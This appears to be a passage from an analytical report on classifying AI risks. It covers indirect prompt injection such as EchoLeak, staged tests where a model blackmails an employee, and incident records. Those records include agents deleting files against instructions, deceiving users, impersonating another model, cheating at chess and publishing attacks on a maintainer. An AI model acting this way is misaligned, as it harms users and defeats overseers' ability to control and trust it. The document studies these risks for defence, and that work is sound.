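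"White-box" is too loose a term to treat as a single assumption. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from published papers and found that some include access to the training data while others expressly exclude it. An analyst should list access to the parameters, access to the training data and the ability to send queries as separate assumptions, because an outsider may have one without the others.

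### What has changed since

In a March 2026 version of their review, which covers papers from 2022 onwards, elShehaby and Matrawy still find most gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical. They suggest that attackers might succeed by making random changes, learning about the detector through a side channel, or training a substitute model on up-to-date data like the target's. They also report that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks, because the gradients an attacker has calculated go out of date.

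In May, the same two researchers used gradient attacks anyway. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a detector against an attacker with full knowledge, an assumption they call highly unrealistic. They reason that a detector that withstands the worst case should do even better against ordinary attackers. With the largest changes they allowed, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against a small, simple model, while more than half succeeded against larger models with special training.

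But a harsh test guarantees safety under milder conditions only if the milder attack is a weaker version of the one tested. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small model's strength to gradient masking, which leaves the attacker no useful gradient to follow. An attacker who makes random changes doesn't use a gradient, so masking it wouldn't protect the model.

Work on malware shows the reverse case, in which an assumption turns out to be unnecessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a gradient-guided search to a detector in actual use. It answers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by arguing that they could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best, since the gradient mainly shows where to look.

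Before classing a risk as hypothetical because an assumption fails, an analyst should check whether the attacker has another way to achieve the same result. For example, gradient attacks on phishing detectors may be hypothetical, but criminals evade those detectors by other methods. A company that dropped evasion from its list of risks would overlook those methods.

### Two threats, link by link

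The table applies the procedure to two threats as of December 2026. In the first, an outsider uses gradients to get past a company's closed intrusion detector. In the second, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection through a web page that an AI agent reads for its user.

| Threat | Enabling assumption | Does it hold? | Evidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | The outsider knows the model's parameters | No | elShehaby and Matrawy: such detectors are internal and closed to outsiders | A leak, or a vendor that ships the model to customers |
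| Gradient attack | The altered traffic still does its damage | Not known | elShehaby and Matrawy: published attacks rarely test this | A tool that alters packets and keeps the attack intact |
| Gradient attack | No other defence stops the attacker | Varies by company | Apruzzese and colleagues: Facebook's spam detector has several layers | Removal or failure of the other layers |
| Hidden instructions | The outsider can put text where the agent will read it | Yes | Anyone can publish a web page | Limiting the agent to approved pages |
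| Hidden instructions | The agent treats the text as an instruction | Yes, in some products | EchoLeak did this to Copilot through material it read; MITRE grades the technique "demonstrated" | A model that reliably separates instructions from data |
| Hidden instructions | The agent can reach private data or take actions | Yes, if the user has connected mail, files or payments | Office assistants work with company data | Narrower permissions |
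| Hidden instructions | No check blocks the harmful step | Varies by product | It held for Copilot until Microsoft's fix in May 2025 | A requirement that the user approve the step |

The gradient attack is hypothetical because its first assumption, that an attacker can get a copy of the detector to study, is false. It would still be hypothetical even if the other two assumptions were true. The first assumption would become true if the company bought a detector that the vendor also sold to anyone, because an attacker could then buy a copy.

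None of the four links in the hidden-instructions threat fails in every system, so the attack is possible against any agent in which all four hold together. Most of the uncertainty is in the last link. Aim Labs' success against Copilot is evidence about one product at one time, so a company that uses a different agent has to test that agent. The threat also requires far less of the attacker, who only needs the agent to visit a page and doesn't have to know anything about the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues' survey could not have revealed this because they asked about access to models and data.

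### Staged tests of misconduct

The procedure also works when the danger comes from the AI system itself. In 2025 the developer Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, where an AI agent takes harmful steps towards a goal against its operator's wishes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the study's best-known scenario. A model acts as an assistant at a fictional company and has an objective. It learns from an email that an employee who might obstruct this objective is having an affair with a colleague, and it blackmails the employee.

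For this to happen in a real office, several things have to be true:

- The agent can read the company's mail and send messages.
- Somebody threatens the objective it is pursuing.
- The mail contains something damaging about that person.
- The agent finds no acceptable way to protect its objective.
- The model chooses blackmail.
- Nobody stops the message.

The first assumption holds for some office assistants today. The second and third will hold now and then in any large organisation. The fourth is more doubtful because the researchers arranged it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test therefore gives evidence about the fifth assumption in cases where the fourth holds, and its blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often agents blackmail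 people at work.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, make a broader complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Enthusiastic researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been giving cues.

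They think some scheming studies have a similar problem, since the experimenters may supply the behaviour that they then report. They cite a well-known story in which GPT-4 supposedly set out to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. The researcher came up with the idea of using TaskRabbit and also did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues' most useful objection for risk classification concerns control conditions. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This might show a worrying ability to hide knowledge, or only that models follow instructions. Shutdown tests can be ambiguous in the same way if the model is told both to finish its task at all costs and to switch itself off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which researchers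 tell a model to recommend dessert A, let it learn that dessert B is better, and see whether it wavers. If it wavers as much as it did in the shutdown test, the shutdown result may reflect confusion between conflicting orders and have little to do with self-preservation.

When OpenAI's o3 model played chess against a strong program, it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept that it often cheated. But they object that the study's definition of a hack also covered merely unexpected moves, which may simply be bad ones. They ask for better methods because they take the possibility of scheming seriously.

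### What a contrived test can still show

Defenders of staged tests can reply that a contrived situation may reveal a tendency that ordinary use does not. In an earlier experiment, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers explicitly declined to estimate how often this would happen in practice and called the result an existence proof. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do this.

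The reply is stronger when many people use the same model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model attempts blackmail in 60% of runs of a staged scenario, and that a similar situation arises naturally in one of every ten million tasks. Over a billion tasks, there would be 100 such situations and about 60 blackmail attempts. Almost every user would find the model harmless, and so would a tester who sampled a few thousand ordinary tasks.

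*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the idea further with the "agentic insider threat", an agent that behaves well in every test and goes wrong only in conditions the tests did not cover. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, which makes it hard to use. No test result before release can count against the threat, so an analyst has no evidence to record. The milder claim that some failures will appear only in situations nobody thought to test is surely right.

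The 60% in the example carries over to real offices only if the behaviour depends on features that the staged and real situations share. If it depends on a particular phrase in the prompt, the forecast of 60 attempts is worthless. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) holds that a test's results should generalise across different situations and scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) before the test can count as a measure of a broad tendency. The scoring guide in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly gives a study the best mark for validity only if the study addresses more mundane explanations, such as memorised text or obedience to instructions.

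Several newer tests try to remove contrived elements. *AM-Bench* (2026) places 35 scenarios in seven industries heavily exposed to AI, including finance, healthcare and law, and leaves out added sources of pressure, so they can't explain any misbehavior that occurs. The scenarios are still invented, though, and some involve uses that the designers only anticipate.

Some projects use human raters or contest rules to check realism. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had 100 people rate its test scenarios, with five raters for each. They rated plausibility as moderate, partly because some scenarios are deliberate attacks on the model. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a contest for examples of agent misbehaviour, excludes contrived prompts and impossible break-ins. Under its rules, an AI that edits a game's code to win qualifies, but ChatGPT hacking the Pentagon does not. The judges also reward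 "viral potential", so the entries can show what misbehaviour is possible but are a poor guide to how common it is.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines this using real tasks for which the institute's staff had used the coding agent Claude Code. Researchers ran these and invented scenarios in the same test software to see whether the model recognises a test from the task or from its surroundings. If real tasks make the model as suspicious as invented ones, it would probably be suspicious in ordinary use too, and the test may still be representative. If the artificial surroundings cause the suspicion, a good result might not hold in ordinary use.

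The staged study of an office agent shows that a model can choose blackmail when its other options are removed. It is "not known" how often real work leaves an agent in that position, or whether a model would make the same choice in a messier situation. People have since reported other misconduct by agents in real use, but a deleted file or a false progress report would not answer either question. The risk should therefore stay unclassified, between hypothetical and realisable, with both questions listed beside it. A good first step on the second question would be a test that gives the agent several honest ways to reach its goal and varies the wording and the workplace.

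## What incident records can and cannot show

Blackmail by an AI agent would become an observed risk after one well-documented case in a real office, but not after a test set at a fictional company. Analysts mostly look for such cases in incident records, which are collections of reported failures. These records are good evidence that a type of failure has happened, but much poorer evidence of how often it happens.

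### Incidents and hazards

The OECD wants countries to report AI failures in the same terms. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give its definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
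- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment

An AI hazard is a similar happening or situation that "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

Two entries in the AI Incident Database illustrate the difference between an incident and a hazard. In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files and their version history during a software repair. This is an incident because somebody lost property. An entry from November concerns passwords and keys that Claude Code had stored in settings files. Developers then published the files without realising what was in them. Researchers reportedly found 31,088 distinct secrets, of which 5,343 still worked. This is a hazard unless somebody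 used them to break in.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* associates incidents with actual harm and hazards with potential harm. A hazard in this sense can be either an observed or a realisable risk. The leaked passwords are an observed risk because the failure is documented in real use, even if nobody lost anything. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is a realisable risk because the known attack was the researchers' own. Both are hazards, so a company that adopts the OECD's terms still has to record whether a failure affected real users or occurred only in a test.

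### How two public records collect cases

People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them before adding them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618. The password leak is number 1846, so the editors had issued at least 228 more by November. That growth depends on how fast editors work and what people send them, as well as on how often AI systems fail.

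The OECD's monitor uses software for most of this work, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label among them. Another model writes a description and checks whether the monitor already lists the event.

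The process runs daily on about 1,000 AI-related events. The OECD says in one place that this identifies around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it identifies 30. The OECD does not verify the articles. It also stops adding articles to an event after four days and warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted twice.

In March 2026 newspapers covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving people. The OECD's monitor lists the whole study as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. Of the 15 articles in the entry, the monitor's models classed 14 as reports of an incident and one as a hazard, because nobody had reported direct harm, although it covered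 the same study. In a count of incidents, one entry can therefore stand for one lost mailbox or for hundreds of cases, and its label depends partly on how journalists told the story.

### Who gets hurt in the reported cases

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., AIES conference, 2025) maps reported harms from systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It combines the AI Incident Database with a similar collection called AIAAIC and keeps the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. It leaves out the OECD's monitor because that database is curated by software and defines incidents more broadly.

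Two of the researchers trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every technical or human failure that contributed. They ended up with 41 kinds of harm, of which these were the most common:

| Harm | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
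| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | 22% |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | 19% |
| Loss of copyright or of rights over one's likeness | 69 | 14% |
| Spreading of false beliefs | 68 | 14% |
| Loss of confidence or trust | 58 | 12% |
| Loss of money or earnings | 52 | 10% |
| Toxic content | 48 | 10% |
| Sexualisation | 46 | 9% |

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as a woman whose face somebody put into a pornographic video, or magazine editors overwhelmed by machine-written stories. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. Hallucination, also called confabulation, contributed to 56 and was the failure that most often harmed users. A company that tests only the accuracy of its model's answers will therefore miss most of the harms in this collection.

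An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues covered all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues suggest that generative AI differs in who it harms. This is plausible, since deepfakes are usually aimed at someone other than the user, but part of the difference may be due to method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

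Some of the 499 incidents are not documented harms, because Li and colleagues coded the worst case when a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the advice had been wrong and the user had suffered badly. This is a reasonable way to identify the kinds of harm at stake, but it makes the table a poor source for the number of people harmed.

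The collection also omits many incidents. Li and colleagues found only 13 incidents that damaged due process, a category that includes invented material in court. Charlotin's list of cases involving such material had 712 by the end of the same year. Many of those decisions came too late for the mapping, but a collection that relies on people to submit newsworthy cases would have missed hundreds of routine rulings anyway.

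### Searching X for scheming

A coding agent that deletes a file and lies about it rarely makes the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the study that became a single entry in the OECD's monitor, looked for such cases in screenshots and shared chats that people had posted on X. It counted both scheming, which combines concealment with a conflicting goal, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only one of the two.

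They narrowed the material down in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 of them at least 5.
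4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot, and mundane explanations must be less plausible than a scheming-related one. The evidence may still be partial, or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three quarters) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

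The incident that scored 8 began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been written to provoke this behavior. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. In a third, a model was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

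Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harms as limited or easy to repair, but Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work, and an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less. They concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most damaging cases better than a hidden goal. An analyst can therefore list "agents delete files against instructions" as an observed risk, but "agents scheme against their users" needs a more cautious entry, because a screenshot of a deleted folder doesn't show why the agent deleted it.

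### How far to trust the scores and the rise

Two experts rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint rating was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot that compared how eight language models and experts classified reports from the AI Incident Database.

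Claude seems to judge such posts about as well as a specialist, but 52 hand-picked posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If it wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 reports would be false. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to limit such errors by telling the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and by reading many of the highest-scoring cases themselves.

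Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. More publicity could produce such a rise without any change in how AI systems behave, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two measures of online discussion. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew from 0.2% to 0.6% of the screened posts. Scoring errors at a constant rate can't explain this, since they would have risen only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts screened.

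Growing use is harder to rule out because neither measure tracks it. If people gave AI agents five times as much work in March as in October, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean that agents misbehaved about as often per task as before. Several popular agent products appeared during those months, including the OpenClaw framework in November 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models, different behaviour and different reporting habits as possible causes, and say that their data cannot separate them. The study is good evidence that credible reports on X increased sharply, but it does not show whether agents became more likely to misbehave.

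The Centre now runs the search as a permanent observatory. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. If the method has stayed the same, the monthly count halved after March and then nearly doubled in July, so a forecast that extended the winter trend into the summer would have been badly wrong.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

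METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has a much smaller collection with more detail on many of its cases. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that clearly went against what its user wanted. METR scores overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task, and the highest is for agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

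Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

That conclusion is true of the listed incidents, but the list could hardly include a case where an agent successfully erased its traces, because nobody would have known to report it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

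The catalogue's sources also limit what it can show about real use. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests of model ability, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. Anthropic's larger share could mean either that its models misbehave most or that it publishes the most about their misbehaviour.

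METR's 44 and the Centre's 698 therefore count different things. METR can read the full transcripts of its own tests, so its catalogue is more useful for finding out how far an agent has gone. The Centre's count is better for following changes over time because the Centre runs the same search each month.

### Counts without a denominator

Public incident records count failures but, like MITRE's grades, leave out the number of uses, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Nobody can calculate from 698 incidents how likely an agent is to deceive its user, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't attempt to. Some tests provide both numbers. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents overstepped their instructions in 10 of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026. That is about 8%, but the institute had switched off the developers' cyber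 safeguards, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use.

The reports are also self-selected. People who post on X about AI tend to work in technology, so coding agents are probably over-represented and hospital chatbots under-represented. A programmer at a bank may see an agent misbehave but not be allowed to share the screenshot. Li and colleagues expect news-based collections to contain too many deepfakes, which make good stories, and too few cases of secret AI use at work, which the people involved want to hide.

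Press attention also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share might mean that a problem is getting better, or that editors have lost interest in it.

Some harms go unrecorded because nobody notices them. A job applicant rejected by a faulty model may not know that a model was involved. Developers can see more than the public, at least for models that run on the developers' own computers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, compared with the few hundred or few thousand in public collections.

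Reports from the big developers would still leave some incidents unrecorded. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to new rules in New York State by calling for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When someone runs an openly available model on a private machine, the model's developer has no log to inspect.

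Even when an incident is reported, the report may not contain enough information to establish its cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents involving agents, and that details such as the user's prompts would help. Without the prompt, an analyst often can't tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or never received it.

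### No failures in 10,000 uses

Sometimes a company does know the number of uses but has seen no failures. For example, an office assistant may have handled 10,000 requests without leaking a file. Under a statistical formula called the rule of three, the failure rate after n uses without a failure is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The derivation is short. If the assistant fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

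(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the released assistant handles a million requests a day, it could leak up to 300 times a day. The true number may be zero, but if the rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 10,000 uses. The company would need about three million uses without a leak to bring the bound down to one leak a day.

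The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If the company's checks catch only one leak in ten, the bound rises tenfold to 3,000 leaks a day. The formula also assumes that future uses resemble the ones tested, so a bound based on ten thousand requests from cooperative employees doesn't apply once an outsider starts sending the assistant hidden instructions.

The absence of a risk from an incident database is weaker evidence that the risk is low than a test that found no failures. The number of trials is unknown, so an analyst can't estimate a failure rate, and there is no way to know what share of failures people would have reported. An analyst should treat the missing entry as "no documented case found" and check separately whether the conditions for the harm exist.

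### Harms that are never an event

Even if every event were reported, incident records would still miss harms that build up slowly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about reporting rules as they stood in April 2026. It uses the term "standing conditions" for mild, continuing harms across a large population, with no clear start and no single incident to isolate. Its main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots.

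About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI. An analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude found severe potential for disempowerment, roughly a loss of control over one's own beliefs or choices, in fewer than one in 1,000, with an increase between late 2024 and late 2025. Both figures have a denominator, which public records lack. Neither shows that the chatbot caused the problem, since some people will have been in distress before they opened the app.

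Reporting laws are poorly suited to small harms that accumulate across many incidents. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It has no provision for adding up smaller harms. The EU's AI Act also treats incidents one at a time, and in most cases requires a report only after harm has occurred.

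Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria on ten cases. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so the case needed attention only once assessors grouped the images, as the criteria allowed. Grouping worked less well for psychological harm. If a harm is always present in every country, a rule triggered by its presence will produce a constant alert, and people will start to ignore it.

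Their remedy, tolerance-based monitoring, comes from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. It has three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.
2. Measure them continuously, in place of occasional studies.
3. Set tolerances, and require a report when a harm spikes, keeps rising or crosses a threshold.

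OpenAI's figures imply roughly 700 million weekly users. If the share showing signs of crisis rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would be about 70,000 more people, but there might be no single event to report. If the maximum tolerated share were set at, say, 0.075%, the rise itself would be reportable.

The OECD's definition of an incident could already cover such a case, since it includes a "circumstance or series of events". The problem is how people collect cases. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and the OECD's own monitor follows a story for four days.

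Tolerance-based monitoring can make existing harm look normal. If the baseline is half a million people in distress, a steady half million will never trigger a report. An absolute limit would avoid this, but somebody has to decide how many people are too many. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and thresholds, developers will in effect set their own baselines. Developers also hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report, so Gomez and colleagues see a case for mandatory reporting.

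## What researchers study and what companies manage

Harms that never occur as incidents are also hard for companies to manage. Companies commonly record risks in a risk register, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a store of risks, with their priorities, owners and plans for reducing them. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to enterprise risk management, tells companies to write down scenarios and estimate the likelihood and impact of each.

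### One row of a register

The row below covers the hidden-instructions threat for an invented company, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An outsider emails hidden instructions to an employee. The office assistant reads them and sends contract files to an outside address. |
| Likelihood | 5% a year without the control |
| Impact | €400,000 in legal costs and lost business |
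| Control | The employee must approve anything the assistant sends outside the company |
| Owner | Head of IT security |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes what the assistant can do |

The expected loss is 5% of €400,000, or €20,000 a year. If the approval step cuts the likelihood to 1%, the expected loss falls to €4,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to €16,000 a year for that step. The owner has to make sure the control works and answer for it on the review date.

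*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends that a register also record its scope and assumptions, how the company identified each risk, and what has changed since. One assumption in this row is that employees read an approval request before they click on it.

Suppose somebody proposes a second row: employees who approve the assistant's work all day gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes. The analyst has no incident from which to estimate a likelihood, so he writes "low" or leaves the cell empty, and the row ends up at the bottom when the company sorts the register by expected loss. The risk also has no obvious owner, because IT runs the software, the personnel department runs the training, and the team's manager mostly wants the work done. At the next review nobody has new evidence or a control to report on, and someone deletes the row to keep the list short,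 without anyone having decided that the risk was small.

Risks often have no owner, even at the companies that build the most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives nine of the twelve developers it assesses a score of 25% or less for defining who owns each risk.

Some companies start from a general list of risks and narrow it down. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list, which gives a public example of each risk where one exists. A company picks the risks that matter for its intended use and plans how to reduce them. It can also document why the other risks don't apply, instead of deleting them, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning.

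### How little research covers systems in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that neither academics nor companies publish much about AI systems in use.

The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. Most came from OpenAlex, an open index of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. A keyword search, followed by a language model's check of titles and abstracts, identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate.

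Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. By this count, there were 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI. In a separate keyword search for high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright, they found 217 academic papers (6%) and 67 corporate ones (4%). These percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers, not of its safety research.

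Companies devoted slightly more of their papers to safety and reliability than academics did, 16% against 12%, so the gap isn't simply between academics and industry. But companies concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing, most of it before release. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are everyday safeguards in AI products.

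Academics and companies also study different subjects. Academics published 53 papers on misinformation, while companies published 8. On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, academics published 28 and companies 24. Because academics published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the corporate papers. This may be because paying customers notice wrong answers, whereas misinformation usually harms other people.

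The keyword search is imprecise, so the 6% and 4% could be too low or too high. It identified medical papers by words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a study of diagnostic advice that mentioned only doctors and patients. It also counted papers that weren't about risk, and only 26% of the medical papers qualified as safety research.

A larger limitation is that Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the source of almost half of METR's agent incidents. Their count therefore leaves out failures that companies have disclosed there. It covers only what companies publish as research, which may be much less than what they know.

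### What developers of AI agents put first

Interviews give a better view of how companies treat risks in their own products. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 35 IBM developers from different teams, all of whom had worked on risks in user-facing AI agents. Before the interview, each developer chose the three of eight principles, such as privacy or accountability, that were most worrying for the product. The developer then rated the relevance of the related risks from IBM's list. The researchers drew five relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them.

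Leaks of personal, proprietary or confidential information were by far the top concern. They appeared in 16 developers' sets, and 13 of those developers ranked a leak first. Inadequate testing of the agent appeared in 14 sets and ranked first in four. One developer said clients always worry about personal details reaching outside tools.

Job losses hardly featured, partly because of the method. Only three developers chose human, social and environmental wellbeing as a principle, so the other 32 could not rank job losses. The one developer whose set included job losses ranked them fourth out of five.

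When developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use the product, 12 failures after release and 11 legal compliance. Nine mentioned business priorities. One of those nine had put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

Developers often could not act on the risks they recognised. Fifteen described risks in components that other teams had built, or risks they considered somebody else's responsibility. One team relied on a tool with a security flaw in another team's code. The other team did not treat the flaw as a priority, so the first had to look for a workaround. Ten developers lacked good ways to assess risks. For example, a developer of a legal agent found it almost impossible to tell which answers were correct.

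Thirteen developers found controls immature, and 17 worried that they were unreliable, since many controls use language models that can make mistakes when checking another model. Other controls limit what the agent can do, which makes the product less useful. Nine developers had postponed safeguards for lack of time.

Poorly understood risks did not always rank low, however. One developer ranked leaks of company data highly because nobody fully knew how to prevent them. This suggests that companies are less likely to leave a risk out of a register because they lack a control for it than because nobody owns it, at least when clients already care about the harm.

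All the developers Lee and colleagues recruited worked at one company and had already dealt with risks in agents. Teams elsewhere may well pay less attention to these risks.

### Generated and recorded risks at work

Researchers can also look for risks without a history by imagining them job by job. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 jobs from a US government database of occupations. For each task, a language model wrote up to five scenarios in which an AI agent causes trouble, then labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent helped a worker or replaced one.

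La Malfa and colleagues used a model to generate 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of samples from their own occupations at an average of 4.03 out of 5. To build their taxonomy, the researchers added 222 recorded incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study that deliberately provoked a group of agents. These additions made up less than 3% of the total, but one of the 15 final categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from incidents. The model probably missed this category because its instructions started from one worker's task, such as examining whether a firm's activities match its objectives.

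The generated scenarios often describe harms that are poorly recorded in incident databases. The second-largest category is capability erosion, with 1,782 scenarios, or 21.3%. Most of these involve workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces, like the employees in the deleted row. The agent assists a worker in 97% of the capability erosion scenarios, so keeping a person involved does not remove the risk and may create it.

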